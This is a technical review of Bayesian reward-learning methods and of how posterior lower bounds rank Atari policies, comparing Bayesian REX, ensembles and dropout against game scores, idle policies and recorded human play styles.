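Dropout can produce many reward functions from one network. During training, the program switches off a random half of the last layer's weights for each pair of episodes, using the same selection, or mask, for every frame of both. Monte Carlo dropout keeps drawing masks after training, and each mask gives a slightly different reward function. Brown and colleagues drew 50 masks and applied each to 100 episodes per policy.

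Dropout takes little computation, but it is unclear what the spread measures. Each term wᵢΦᵢ of a return is kept or dropped with equal probability, so the variance over masks is ¼ Σ (wᵢΦᵢ)². The number of labels can affect this variance only through the trained weights. A true posterior narrows as informative labels accumulate, but the dropout distribution need not, according to a 2016 result by Ian Osband that Brown and colleagues cite. On Atari games, dropout often failed to flag an inactive policy as risky.

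### Fitting a Gaussian instead of sampling

More recent methods for learning from preferences often replace the chain with a faster approximation. The Laplace approximation finds the most probable weights and fits a normal distribution around them, using the curvature of the log posterior there to set the width. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies it to the last layer of a language model's reward model, which has about 512 weights and sits on top of a frozen network. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares a similar method with others.

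With a normal prior of variance 1/λ for each weight and β = 1, the inverse of the covariance matrix works out as

Σ⁻¹ = λI + Σ over labels of p(1 − p)·ddᵀ

where I is the identity matrix, d is the difference in feature sums between the two episodes and p is the probability that the fitted reward gives to the label. The formula shows what each label contributes. A label that the fitted reward already predicts with a probability of 0.98 adds only about 0.02 times ddᵀ, while one at 0.5 adds 0.25 times.

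A label also gives no information about weight changes that leave the difference in reward between its two demonstrations the same. In the shooting game, the preferred demonstration had 4 more targets and 40 more steps. Raising the value of a target by 10 and lowering that of a step by 1 doesn't change the difference, so the prior's full uncertainty remains in that direction. Idle's 1,000 steps then multiply that uncertainty. Given the covariance matrix, the Gaussian formula gives the lower bound without sampling. But a single Gaussian can't represent several separate groups of plausible rewards, and Ramachandran and Amir warn that reward posteriors typically have more than one peak.

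Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, let all the layers of the network vary, but only in a few directions. They first train the network briefly on a small set of labels and record how its weights move. They extract a few main directions from these movements and keep a normal distribution over positions along them. An extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements, updates the distribution after every label. One can then draw as many reward networks from the distribution as needed.

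On simulated control tasks, the method matched or beat four other Bayesian approaches in calibration and in the number of labels needed, and it ran much faster. Unlike Bayesian REX, it requires each sampled network to score every episode again when ranking policies, because the features differ between networks. The method also treats any change outside the chosen directions as impossible, which can make the distribution too narrow.

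### Sampling Q-values first

Work on learning from actions has attacked the cost of solving the environment. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) presents a sampler, ValueWalk, that proposes optimal Q-values instead of rewards. Going from Q-values to a reward takes one step:

R(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − γ·E[ max over a′ of Q*(s′, a′) ]

If an action has a Q-value of 10, the best action in the next state has a Q-value of 8, and γ = 0.9, then the reward is 10 − 0.9 × 8 = 2.8. The likelihood depends only on the Q-values, so the program never has to search for a best policy.

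*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) drops the chain entirely. Its method, QVIRL, trains a network that outputs a mean and standard deviation for each Q-value, along with the correlations between Q-values. Training adjusts this distribution to fit the demonstrations while staying close to the prior. QVIRL can learn from raw pixels, and on the Atari games Pong and Space Invaders its policies scored close to those of a strong method that learns a point estimate.

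AVRIL, an earlier method of this kind, kept only a point estimate of the Q-values, which makes its reward posterior too narrow. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that AVRIL's uncertainty estimates were unreliable for choosing new demonstrations. Bajgar and colleagues measured the problem on 100 random 8-by-8 grid worlds, with five short demonstrations in each. AVRIL's 90 per cent intervals contained a cell's true reward only 52 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for QVIRL and 89 per cent for ValueWalk.

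A method can give good intervals for single cells but a poor lower tail for a policy's return. Bajgar and colleagues used 5,000 ValueWalk samples as a reference posterior. They trained policies to maximise either the average return or the CVaR at 10 per cent under each method's own posterior, then scored them on the reference. A score of 0 corresponds to a random policy's true return and 100 to the best policy's.

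| Policy | True return | Average over the reference posterior | CVaR at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, trained on average | 75.4 | 112.1 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, trained on CVaR | 75.8 | 107.7 | 62.1 |
| QVIRL, trained on average | 70.8 | 106.4 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, trained on CVaR | 66.9 | 89.6 | 49.7 |
| best policy under the true reward | 100.0 | 64.0 | −4.1 |
| random policy | 0.0 | 5.4 | −17.1 |

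Training on QVIRL's own CVaR changed the CVaR under the reference by less than the margin of error and lowered the average by 17 points. Policies trained on CVaR reached a reference CVaR of 49.7 with QVIRL and 62.1 with ValueWalk. Bajgar and colleagues take this gap as a sign that QVIRL represents the tail of the posterior less faithfully than its mean.

The truly best policy ranks below all four learned policies on both posterior scores, and its CVaR is not far above that of random behaviour. The demonstrations covered at most 25 of the 64 cells, and the best policy does not avoid the others, where the posterior still allows negative rewards. The learned policies have an advantage because they were optimised for posteriors based on the same demonstrations. Improving the best policy's ranking would require demonstrations from the missing cells rather than a better sampler, since ValueWalk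 can already sample from the exact posterior.

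## Atari results for partly trained and inactive policies

The main test of the lower bound uses five Atari games, with the game score as the true reward. Brown and colleagues gave Bayesian REX 12 recorded episodes per game, ranked by score, and used the resulting posterior to rate policies that were not among the recordings. They compared these ratings with the policies' actual scores.

### The candidates and the hidden score

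Four candidates in each game are snapshots of one agent trained on the real game score with proximal policy optimisation, a standard algorithm. They are labelled A to D, from weakest to strongest. In four games, the snapshots were taken after 25, 325, 800 and 1,450 training updates. In the racing game Enduro, the agent scored nothing until much later, so its snapshots were taken between 3,125 and 4,875 updates.

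Some snapshots score higher than any of the demonstrations. In Beam Rider the best demonstration scored 1,332, while D averages 2,587, and in Enduro the figures are 84 and 200. Ordering A to D is still fairly easy, because the demonstrations also came from snapshots of agents trained by the same algorithm on the same score.

The fifth candidate, No-Op, takes the "do nothing" action at every step, which tests whether length alone can produce a good rating. For three games, the candidates also include policies trained on a learned reward, either the mean reward under the posterior or the most probable one (the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, reward).

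The score appears on the screen, so a reward model could learn to predict reward from it. *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020) found that a reward model for Seaquest could predict reward just by detecting changes in the score's pixels, and its output became quite noisy when the score was removed. In Breakout, the model mostly tracked the ball, and removing the score made no difference. Brown and colleagues masked the score, the lives, the level number and the count of remaining enemies. Their ranking of the demonstrations followed the true score, so it contained no mistakes.

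Each cell below gives a policy's average return over the sampled rewards, its lower bound (the 5th percentile) and its average game score, in that order. The averages come from 100 episodes per policy.

| Policy | Beam Rider | Breakout | Enduro | Seaquest | Space Invaders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 17.1 / 7.9 / 481 | 1.5 / 0.5 / 2 | 324.7 / 48.2 / 7 | 24.3 / 10.8 / 339 | 45.1 / 20.6 / 195 |
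| B | 22.7 / 11.9 / 703 | 6.3 / 3.7 / 16 | 328.9 / 52.0 / 26 | 53.6 / 24.1 / 827 | 108.9 / 48.7 / 436 |
| C | 45.5 / 24.9 / 1,829 | 10.6 / 5.8 / 28 | 424.5 / 135.8 / 145 | 56.0 / 25.4 / 872 | 148.7 / 63.6 / 575 |
| D | 57.6 / 31.5 / 2,587 | 13.9 / 6.2 / 41 | 526.2 / 192.9 / 200 | 55.8 / 25.3 / 888 | 150.5 / 63.8 / 598 |
| trained on mean reward | – | – | 1,206.9 / 547.5 / 497 | – | 417.4 / 171.7 / 1,144 |
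| trained on MAP reward | – | 98.2 / −370.2 / 401 | 395.2 / 113.3 / 134 | – | 360.2 / 145.0 / 928 |
| No-Op | 102.5 / −1,557.1 / 0 | 41.2 / 1.0 / 0 | 245.9 / −31.7 / 0 | 2,471.6 / 842.5 / 0 | 18.8 / 3.8 / 0 |

### The five games

The lower bound succeeds most clearly on Beam Rider, a shooting game. No-Op leaves the ship idle and survives until the emulator stops the game after 99,994 steps, and its average return is nearly twice that of D, the best policy on the list. But No-Op's lower bound is far below that of even the weakest snapshot, so ranking by the bound instead of the average selects D rather than No-Op.

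In Breakout the player bounces a ball off a paddle to break rows of bricks. No-Op never releases the ball, so it never loses it. It ranks above all four snapshots by average return. Ranking by the lower bound puts it below B, C and D but still just above A, even though A scores two points and No-Op scores none.

Ranking by the bound leads to a more serious mistake with the MAP policy, which scores 401, about ten times as much as D, but has the lowest bound of all. Choosing by the bound would select D, whereas ranking by average return correctly puts the MAP policy first. Brown and colleagues suggest that the posterior had too little evidence about such good play. The best demonstration scored only 32, and none of the demonstrations ruled out the possibility that a player should hit only the lower bricks.

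The figures fit this explanation. The MAP policy's episodes last 8,780 steps and No-Op's last 7,000, so length cannot explain much of the difference in uncertainty, but the gap between average and bound is 468 for the MAP policy and 40 for No-Op. Rewards vary much less across the posterior for a screen on which nothing happens than for the screens that a strong player reaches.

Both measures fail in Seaquest, a submarine game. No-Op again lasts 99,994 steps. Its average return is 44 times D's and its lower bound is 33 times D's, so a cautious user would choose the policy that does nothing. Both measures also rank C slightly above D, but the two policies' true scores differ by only 15 points.

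In Enduro and Space Invaders, the lower bound and the average both rank all seven policies correctly. Doing nothing doesn't prolong either game. In Enduro the idle car moves slowly and loses the race after 3,322 steps, about as soon as A and B do. In Space Invaders the aliens shoot the idle player after 504 steps on average. These results show that the posterior can rank policies that perform much better than the demonstrations, but they give no reason to prefer the bound to the average.

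### How many pairs each measure orders correctly

The counts below are tallied from the published tables and do not appear in the paper. A pair is correct if the policy with the higher game score also has the higher rating. The last column ranks the policies by average episode length alone, with no reward model.

| Game | Pairs | By average return | By lower bound | By episode length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
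| Beam Rider | 10 | 6 | 10 | 6 |
| Breakout | 15 | 11 | 9 | 11 |
| Enduro | 21 | 21 | 21 | 20 |
| Seaquest | 10 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| Space Invaders | 21 | 21 | 21 | 20 |
| Total | 77 | 64 | 66 | 63 |

The average and the bound have similar totals because the bound's gains on some pairs nearly cancel its losses on others. Both order 29 of the 30 pairs of snapshots correctly. In the 25 pairs that include No-Op, the idle policy, the bound orders 19 correctly and the average 13. The remaining 22 pairs compare policies trained on learned rewards with the snapshots and with each other. The average orders all 22 correctly and the bound 18. The bound's caution improved the ranking of No-Op in Beam Rider and Breakout, but it also ranked a very good policy too low in Breakout.

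Ranking policies by episode length works almost as well as ranking them by either measure. Length gets only 13 pairs wrong, apart from a tie between A and B in Enduro. Better players usually survive longer, so the correct order of A to D is weak evidence that the posterior has captured what raises the score. In at least some games, it has captured something beyond survival. In Space Invaders, D has shorter episodes than C but scores higher, and both measures rank it higher. Both measures also order A and B correctly in Enduro, despite their equal episode lengths.

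For someone who has to deploy one policy, the top of each ranking matters more than the totals. Ranking by average return puts a policy that scores zero first in Beam Rider and Seaquest, while ranking by the bound does so only in Seaquest. In Breakout, the bound puts a mediocre policy first instead of an excellent one. The bound therefore has a modest advantage if the main danger is deploying a useless policy, but the evidence comes from only five games with one posterior each. The published tables give no margins of error for the ratings.

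### Reward per step

Dividing each rating by the average episode length shows why No-Op does so well in some games and so badly in others.

| Game | D, average per step | No-Op, average per step | D, bound per step | No-Op, bound per step | No-Op's length as a multiple of D's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 0.019 | 0.001 | 0.011 | −0.016 | 34 |
| Breakout | 0.014 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.0001 | 6.9 |
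| Enduro | 0.135 | 0.074 | 0.050 | −0.010 | 0.85 |
| Seaquest | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.011 | 0.008 | 44 |
| Space Invaders | 0.177 | 0.037 | 0.075 | 0.008 | 0.59 |

In Seaquest the average reward per step is almost the same for No-Op and D, so No-Op's return is 44 times as high because its episodes are 44 times as long. No-Op's lower bound per step is a quarter lower than D's, which isn't nearly enough to offset the difference in length. For No-Op's bound on return to fall below D's, the 5th percentile of its reward per step would have to be under about 0.00025, and it is more than 30 times that.

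In Beam Rider, No-Op's 5th percentile per step is negative, so its 99,994 steps push its bound far below zero even though they raise its average. The Gaussian formula predicts this for long, uniform episodes.

Even the bound's partial success against No-Op in Breakout depends on when the episode stopped. No-Op's bound per step is barely positive, and its episodes end after 7,000 steps. If it ran for 99,994 steps and kept collecting reward at the same rate, its average return would be about 589 and its bound about 14, and it would rank first on both measures. A constant rate is a reasonable assumption because very little changes on the screen while the ball stays put. Brown and colleagues don't explain the shorter run, and they let the same policy play for 99,994 steps when they tested other uncertainty estimates.

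An experiment with a fixed reward for survival points the same way. *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (2019) gave an agent +1 at every step, whatever it did. This was enough for moderate scores in some games but not for learning to play Seaquest or Enduro, where, according to the paper, doing nothing can make an episode arbitrarily long. (No-Op's Enduro episodes in the 2020 test nevertheless ended after 3,322 steps.)

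Hiding the ends of episodes is one way to prevent this. In the Atari experiments of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), the agent received no signal when it lost a life or the game ended, so each game became one continuous episode. The researchers did this because the end of an episode reveals information about the task, and they wanted the agent to learn only from preferences.

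Another option is to rank policies by reward per step. On the 2020 figures, this would order about 70 of the 77 pairs correctly with either measure, and the bound per step would put No-Op below all four snapshots in every game. But that result comes from choosing the correction after seeing the failures. The MAP policy in Breakout would still have the lowest bound, and in other tasks the correction could favour a policy that earns points quickly and then crashes.

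### The 2019 version of the test

Brown and Niekum ran a similar test in 2019 and got the opposite result in two games. They took the features from a network trained only to reproduce the ranking of the demonstrations, made the absolute values of the weights sum to 1, and used 30 episodes per policy.

In Breakout, ranking by the bound put all seven policies in the right order. No-Op ran for the full 99,994 steps and had an average return of 6,256, but its bound was −134.9, the lowest of the seven. A policy trained on that year's MAP reward scored 420 and had the highest bound, 75.7. Ranking by average return put No-Op first and ordered 15 of the 21 pairs correctly.

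In Enduro, the lower bound ranked the best of six policies last. That policy scored 570 and had a bound of −176.5, while policy C scored 149 and had the highest bound, −127.9. By a count from the published table, the bound ordered 6 of the 15 pairs of policies correctly, and the average return ordered 14 correctly.

Episode length again explains much of the failure. All six policies had a negative 5th percentile per step. The best policy's was about −0.022 and A's about −0.049, so the best policy looked safer per step. But it raced for 8,092 steps, compared with 3,322 for A, so its total was lower. A long episode can lower the total for a skilled policy as well as for an idle one.

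Brown and Niekum suspected that their features had overfitted to the rankings and planned to train them on additional tasks. The 2020 version did this, and the bound then succeeded in Enduro but failed on the best Breakout policy. It is unclear which change mattered, because the features, the scaling of the weights, the prior and the policies trained on learned rewards all differed between the two versions. The bound's results for a game are nevertheless sensitive to such choices, and a user without a score can't directly tell which version to trust.

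### Adding preferences about the misjudged policies

Brown and colleagues fixed the two failures by adding recordings of the policies they had misjudged using the posterior. For Breakout they added one episode of the MAP policy, ranked above the 12 demonstrations, and one episode of No-Op, ranked below them. For Seaquest they added a 3,000-step segment of No-Op. They then ran the sampler again. The table shows the lower bounds before and after.

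| Policy | Breakout, before | Breakout, after | Seaquest, before | Seaquest, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 10.8 | −0.5 |
| B | 3.7 | 5.5 | 24.1 | 2.0 |
| C | 5.8 | 12.1 | 25.4 | 2.1 |
| D | 6.2 | 17.1 | 25.3 | 1.5 |
| trained on MAP reward | −370.2 | 289.1 | – | – |
| No-Op | 1.0 | −13.5 | 842.5 | −578.2 |

The bound now orders all 15 pairs correctly in Breakout, up from 9, and 8 of 10 in Seaquest, up from 5. In Seaquest, No-Op drops to last place, but D, the best policy, falls below B as well as C.

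After the repair, the average return and the lower bound rank the policies in the same order in both games. The improvement therefore comes from the new preferences, and the lower bound adds nothing to the ranking once they are included. The original demonstrations had no long episode marked as bad, and a single recording of idle play supplied one.

Every pair that the repair changed from wrong to right includes a policy whose recording had just been labeled, so the result does not test the repair on new policies. A stronger test would label No-Op and then rate a different useless policy, such as one that moves constantly but never shoots.

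The negative returns also appear to conflict with Bayesian REX's prior, which was supposed to exclude every reward under which the lowest-ranked demonstration has a negative return. In the repaired Breakout run, No-Op's recording ranks lowest, yet No-Op's average return over the posterior is −5.0. The sampler therefore can't have applied this rule to the new recording, where it would have blocked most of the correction. The paper doesn't mention any change to the prior.

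### Choosing what to ask

Brown and colleagues could compare the ratings with the game scores before deciding which recordings to add. Without scores, a user needs some other way to find the most useful question. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2018), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use the quantile of policy loss for this purpose. Their method, ActiveVaR, works as follows:

1. Sample rewards from the posterior given the demonstrations so far.
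2. Find the best policy under the most probable reward.
3. For each possible starting state, compute this policy's loss under every sampled reward, as in Brown and Niekum's regret bound.
4. Take the 95th percentile of these losses and ask the demonstrator what to do in the state where it is highest.
5. Add the answer to the demonstrations and repeat until the highest percentile falls below a chosen limit.

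The limit can be a percentage of the best achievable return, which is easier to interpret than a raw loss. With a limit of 5 per cent, the robot stops asking when its policy is, with high confidence, within 5 per cent of the best return from every state. This version only works for tasks where the best return is positive, because the loss is divided by it.

An older rule has the agent ask about the state where the demonstrator's action is hardest to predict. In one small grid world, this rule and ActiveVaR led to the same first question. Under the older rule, the agent then asked about another cell next to a blue area. It could not avoid that area from that side of the grid, so the answer could not improve its policy. Under ActiveVaR, it asked instead about a cell next to a yellow area, where the answer could help it choose a better policy.

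On 8-by-8 grids with 48 features, ActiveVaR reduced policy loss faster than both this older rule and random questions. In another version, the robot demonstrates its own policy from the riskiest state, and a person marks the good and bad parts. A competing method, ARC, learned more per question but took 866 seconds to choose each one, while ActiveVaR took 0.01 seconds.

ActiveVaR did only slightly better than random questions in that second experiment, where the features were dense and almost any question was informative. Its lead was much larger when rewards were sparse and few starting states were informative. On one such grid, random questions required on average 3.45 times more demonstrations to bring the worst-case loss below 0.01.

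The method also helped a simulated robot learn where to put a vase or a spoon on a cluttered table. At each step, the robot requested a demonstration for the riskiest of 50 random table layouts. Over 100 trials, this led to smaller placement errors than requesting demonstrations for random layouts. The 95th percentile stayed above the actual worst error and moved closer to it with more demonstrations. A program with a known reward generated the demonstrations, but the learned weights were later tried on a real robot.

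Later comparisons are mixed. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* tests ActiveVaR against rules that choose the question with the highest expected information. On 8-by-8 grids where the agent could start anywhere, ActiveVaR roughly matched them. On 10-by-10 grids with only two starting states, it did worse than a rule that gives more weight to states the policy visits often. That rule reached zero true regret by the 50th question.

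The same paper describes a case where ActiveVaR queries the less useful state. An agent makes two choices in a row without knowing which option is better in either. The first choice gains or loses 2 points, and the second gains or loses 10. The possible loss is highest from the first state, because the agent could get both choices wrong, so ActiveVaR queries the first choice. With γ = 0.9 and both states equally likely as starting points, this query lowers the expected regret from 10.5 to 9.5, whereas querying the second choice would have lowered it to 1. The paper still calls ActiveVaR a strong option in practice.

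ActiveVaR can't run unmodified on Atari because it requires the best policy for every sampled reward. With a fixed list of candidates, one could instead compare the preferred policy with the best candidate under each reward. In Breakout, this would draw attention to the MAP policy, which has the highest average return but a return of −370 or less under 5% of the sampled rewards.

In Seaquest, the same procedure would probably never produce a query about No-Op. Under about 95 per cent of the sampled rewards, No-Op earns at least 842.5, while D averages 55.8, so No-Op would show almost no regret against the other candidates. A rule based on uncertainty can't detect an error that nearly all the sampled rewards share. Watching the top-ranked policy for a few minutes would reveal the error.

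## Atari results for optimised policies, human play and other uncertainty estimates

Developers without a score to train on cannot make snapshots like A to D, so their candidates are more likely to be agents trained on the learned reward, and perhaps recordings of people doing the task. Brown and colleagues tested the lower bound on both, and also computed it with an ensemble and with dropout instead of the posterior.

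### Agents trained on the learned reward

One test in Beam Rider compares an agent trained on the game score, an agent trained on the MAP reward from the posterior, and an agent from an earlier version of Bayesian REX. The third agent had learned to alternate between pressing left and right, which keeps its ship between two of the enemies' firing lanes. The ship survives for a very long time but hits almost nothing. Brown and colleagues cut every run to 2,000 steps, so surviving longer could not raise a rating.

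| Agent | Average return | Lower bound | Game score |
|---|---|---|---|
| trained on the game score | 36.7 | 19.5 | 2,135 |
| trained on the learned reward | 68.1 | 38.1 | 649 |
| left-right trick | 28.8 | 10.2 | 2 |

The average and the bound both correctly rank the trick last. But they rate the agent trained on the learned reward about twice as highly as the agent trained on the score, even though the latter earned more than three times as many points. Using the bound instead of the average hardly helps, because the spread of returns doesn't mark the overrated agent as risky. Its bound is 56 per cent of its average, compared with 53 per cent for the better agent.

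The posterior's ranking looks better over whole games. In full episodes, agents trained on the mean and MAP rewards averaged 5,737 and 5,283 points, about twice snapshot D's 2,665. They score more slowly than D but last more than three times as long. A user who cares about the final score could accept this ranking, but the 2,000-step test shows that the learned reward per step doesn't track points per step.

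Training on a reward from the posterior can inflate the bound as well as the average. Suppose the features can express the true reward, with weights w*. The error in each sampled weight vector wᵢ has two parts: b, the average error over all the samples, and dᵢ, which differs from sample to sample and averages zero. The return of policy π under sample i is then

V(π, Rᵢ) = w*·Φ(π) + b·Φ(π) + dᵢ·Φ(π)

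The average return is the sum of the first two terms, and the lower bound adds the 5th percentile of the third. The bound therefore allows only for errors on which the samples disagree, and it includes the shared error b·Φ(π) in full. Training on the mean reward favours behaviour that raises w*·Φ(π) + b·Φ(π), even if the gain comes only from the shared error. If a change in behaviour adds 20 points of shared error, lowers the 5th percentile of the third term by 4 and leaves the true return unchanged, the bound rises by 16. The same can happen with the MAP reward, which fits the same preferences as the other samples and is likely to share their errors.

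Training can also lower the bound if it leads an agent to states where the samples disagree. This would explain the low bound of the MAP policy in Breakout.

In the 2020 paper's main results, the agent trained on the mean reward scores 488 points in Enduro and the MAP agent scores 135, but two appendix tables and the paper's discussion of Enduro swap the names. The names here follow the main results because the tables of bounds agree with them wherever the scores differ enough to tell the agents apart.

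### The 2019 and 2020 versions compared

In 2019, Brown and Niekum used full episodes to rate agents trained on the mean and MAP rewards in all five games. In Beam Rider, the mean-reward agent had the highest bound of six policies, 61.2, but scored 879, while snapshot D had a bound of 9.6 and scored 2,619. In its worst episode, the mean-reward agent scored 44 points, compared with 852 for D. The mean-reward agent lasted nearly three times as long as D, but here the longer episodes didn't make up for its slow scoring.

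In Seaquest, the MAP agent ranked second by the lower bound, although snapshots B, C and D each outscored it by more than 200 points. The results were much better in Space Invaders, where both agents scored about 1,440 and had bounds above 100, while no snapshot scored more than 602 or had a bound above 34.

Grouping all pairs in both versions by policy type shows where the bound helps. The counts come from the published tables, with ties counted as errors.

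| Pairs | 2019, by average | 2019, by bound | 2020, by average | 2020, by bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| two snapshots | 27 of 30 | 25 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| No-Op and any other policy | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 13 of 25 | 19 of 25 |
| at least one agent trained on a learned reward, without No-Op | 36 of 45 | 29 of 45 | 22 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| all | 63 of 81 | 60 of 81 | 64 of 77 | 66 of 77 |

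In both versions, the bound does better than the average on pairs that include No-Op and worse on pairs that include an agent trained on a learned reward, so the totals depend heavily on which policies are compared. The 2019 tests included No-Op only in Breakout, so few pairs could give the bound this advantage. Ranking the 2019 policies by episode length alone would have ordered 66 of the 81 pairs correctly, more than either the bound or the average did.

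Brown and Niekum acknowledged that the posterior was less useful for ranking in some of the games. The 2020 bound is clearly better at ranking the snapshots. Its higher count for trained agents is harder to interpret, because the 2020 tables have no full-episode bounds for these agents in Beam Rider or Seaquest, two of the games where the 2019 bound gave the wrong result for them.

The new features probably account for part of the change. Brown and colleagues trained the features in three ways, then trained agents on the resulting rewards and compared their game scores. With only the label-free tasks, such as predicting actions, agents scored zero in Enduro and less than 200 in Beam Rider. With only the ranking, they did well in most games and scored 1,482 in Space Invaders, compared with 1,119 when the features were trained on both. Training on both did better than the ranking alone in three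 of the five games. This comparison requires the true score, which a developer with an unknown reward doesn't have. It also measures how well agents learn from a reward, and a reward that works for training may still rank finished policies badly.

### Recordings of human play

One of the paper's authors also recorded games played in deliberately different styles. Rating these recordings tests the posterior on play that no learning algorithm produced. Each style has only one recording, so its rating describes a single episode rather than an average.

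The lower bound ranked four 1,000-step recordings of Beam Rider in the same order as their game scores. Good play scored 1,092 and had a bound of 5.8, and bad play scored 396 and had a bound of 4.5. In the third recording, the player imitated real play by moving and shooting as much as possible while trying not to hit enemies. It scored 176 and had a bound of 2.4, lower than that of bad play, so the posterior rewards more than movement and firing. In the fourth, the player didn't shoot and steered into enemy bullets, which gave a score of 0 and a bound of 0.8.

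In Enduro, the recordings all lasted 3,325 steps, and both measures again ordered them correctly. Good driving scored 177, with a bound of −113.2. Repeatedly passing cars and then letting them back in front scored 44, with a bound of −130.4. Staying beside the last car and ramming other cars both scored 0, with bounds of −160.6 and −214.3 respectively.

The bound looks less reliable in comparisons between these recordings and the trained policies. In Enduro, an idle car scores 0 and snapshot A scores 7 in episodes of almost the same length, but their bounds are −31.7 and 48.2. Both rank above the good human driver, who scores 177. In Beam Rider, the good player's bound per step is about the same as snapshot A's, but the player earns three times as many points per step. The error is reversed in Space Invaders, where the good player has a higher bound than snapshot D (89.2 versus 63.8) but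 a lower score (515 versus 598).

Brown and colleagues don't make these comparisons, which assume that the same posterior produced all the ratings for a game. A single recording is also a noisy measure of a player. Still, the gap in Enduro is large. The demonstrations came from agents trained by one algorithm, and people may reach screens that those agents rarely do. If so, the posterior can rank several human styles correctly against each other and still rank all of them wrongly against the trained policies.

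Space Invaders had the widest range of styles, and the recordings differed in length.

| Style | Score | Steps | Bound, whole recording | Bound, first 600 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays as well as possible | 515 | 1,225 | 89.2 | 22.8 |
| shoots only the second and fourth columns of aliens | 315 | 728 | 25.9 | 15.0 |
| fires rapidly without dodging | 210 | 638 | 18.6 | 17.1 |
| shoots at its own shelters | 80 | 712 | 20.6 | 13.3 |
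| hides behind a shelter | 0 | 938 | 39.0 | 13.8 |
| fires but tries to miss | 0 | 867 | 29.9 | 11.3 |
| keeps moving and never shoots | 0 | 722 | 19.8 | 11.9 |
| seeks enemy fire | 0 | 266 | −13.2 | – |

For the whole recordings, ranking by the bound gives almost the same order as ranking by length. The only difference is that two neighbouring styles, the player who shoots the shelters and the one who keeps moving, are swapped. The player who hides without firing a shot ranks second, above the player who earned 315 points. Ranking by the average gives the same order as ranking by the bound, so using a lower quantile doesn't correct this mistake.

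Brown and colleagues then rated only the first part of each recording. Their table's caption gives the cut-off as 6,000 steps, but the text and the table's length column give 600, which must be right because no recording lasts 6,000 steps. The player who sought enemy fire is left out because that game ended before the cut-off.

With recordings of equal length, the three best-scoring styles take the top three places. Among the other seven styles, the bound correctly orders 16 of the 18 pairs with different scores, up from 10, and the average correctly orders 17. Both rank the player who fires without dodging (210 points) above the one who shoots two columns (315 points). This may not be an error, because the score column still shows totals for the whole recordings. The first player lasted 638 steps, so it probably scored most of its points within the first 600, but the second may have scored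 more of its points later.

Equal run lengths remove the credit for survival, but the rewards can still be wrong. The three Beam Rider agents also had runs of equal length, and the bound was still higher for the one with the lower score.

### Ensembles and dropout

Brown and colleagues repeated the ratings with the five-network ensemble and with dropout. The counts below use the same 77 pairs as the 2020 results for Bayesian REX. Each cell gives the number of pairs that average return puts in the right order, followed by the number that the lower bound does.

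| Game | Pairs | Bayesian REX | Ensemble | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 10 | 6 / 10 | 10 / 5 | 6 / 10 |
| Breakout | 15 | 11 / 9 | 8 / 8 | 10 / 10 |
| Enduro | 21 | 21 / 21 | 20 / 18 | 15 / 14 |
| Seaquest | 10 | 5 / 5 | 6 / 6 | 6 / 6 |
| Space Invaders | 21 | 21 / 21 | 20 / 10 | 21 / 21 |
| Total | 77 | 64 / 66 | 64 / 47 | 58 / 61 |

The comparison slightly favours Bayesian REX, because its No-Op run in Breakout was much shorter than the others. If that run had lasted as long as the others and kept earning reward at the same rate, Bayesian REX would get 63 pairs right on either measure.

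The ensemble's lower bound ranks No-Op last in every game except Space Invaders. In Seaquest, where Bayesian REX ranks No-Op first, the ensemble gives No-Op a bound of −28,210 and every other policy a bound of at least −2,622. The ensemble's average ranks No-Op last in all five games, so a developer who only wanted to avoid idle policies could have used a plain average over five networks.

The ensemble's bound is much worse at ranking policies that play the game. In Beam Rider, the snapshots have bounds of −119.5 for A, −63.7 for B, −173.8 for C and −304.0 for D, so D, the best snapshot, ranks last. Their ensemble averages of 0, 76.1, 201.3 and 282.0 put them in the right order. In Space Invaders, the two agents with the highest scores have bounds of about −390 and rank below No-Op, whose bound is −312, although their averages are the highest on the list.

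Part of the problem is that A's average return is subtracted from each network's predictions. A's average is then exactly zero under all five networks, so its bound reflects only the variation between episodes. The bound of any other policy also reflects how much the networks' estimates of its difference from A vary. This favours A and policies that behave like it. The subtraction doesn't affect the order by average return, because it shifts every policy's average by the same amount.

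A different baseline wouldn't fix the rankings in Breakout or Seaquest, where A ranks above every other policy even by the ensemble's average. The Breakout figures are also odd because the 5th percentile is above the average for both the mean-reward agent (−867 against −5,390) and the MAP agent. This could only happen if a few episodes had extremely low returns, so the entries may be misprints.

Lower bounds computed with dropout produce different ranking errors. They put No-Op first in Breakout (3,912, against 77 for the next policy) and Seaquest (10,479, against 320), and second in Enduro, behind only the best driver. In Enduro, the learned reward per step is about twice as high for the idle car as for snapshot A. Both policies last 3,322 steps, but their bounds are 850 and 398, so long episodes can't explain No-Op's high rank.

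In Beam Rider, the dropout bound behaves much like the Bayesian REX bound. No-Op has a higher average return than every snapshot, but its bound is −3,386, far below all the others. However, the two best agents, which both score more than 5,000, also have negative bounds and rank below A, which scores 454.

A method that recognises a known bad policy may still work poorly for training. An agent trained on the ensemble's reward scored 0 in Seaquest, although the ensemble rates No-Op far below every other policy in that game. Agents trained with dropout also scored 0 in Seaquest, but they averaged 7,243 in Beam Rider, higher than any agent trained with Bayesian REX or the ensemble.

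### Later tests

A limited search of papers published since June 2020 found no independent replication of the Atari ranking tests. The closest later experiments test related uses of the reward posterior and come from groups that include Daniel Brown, the first author of the 2019 and 2020 papers.

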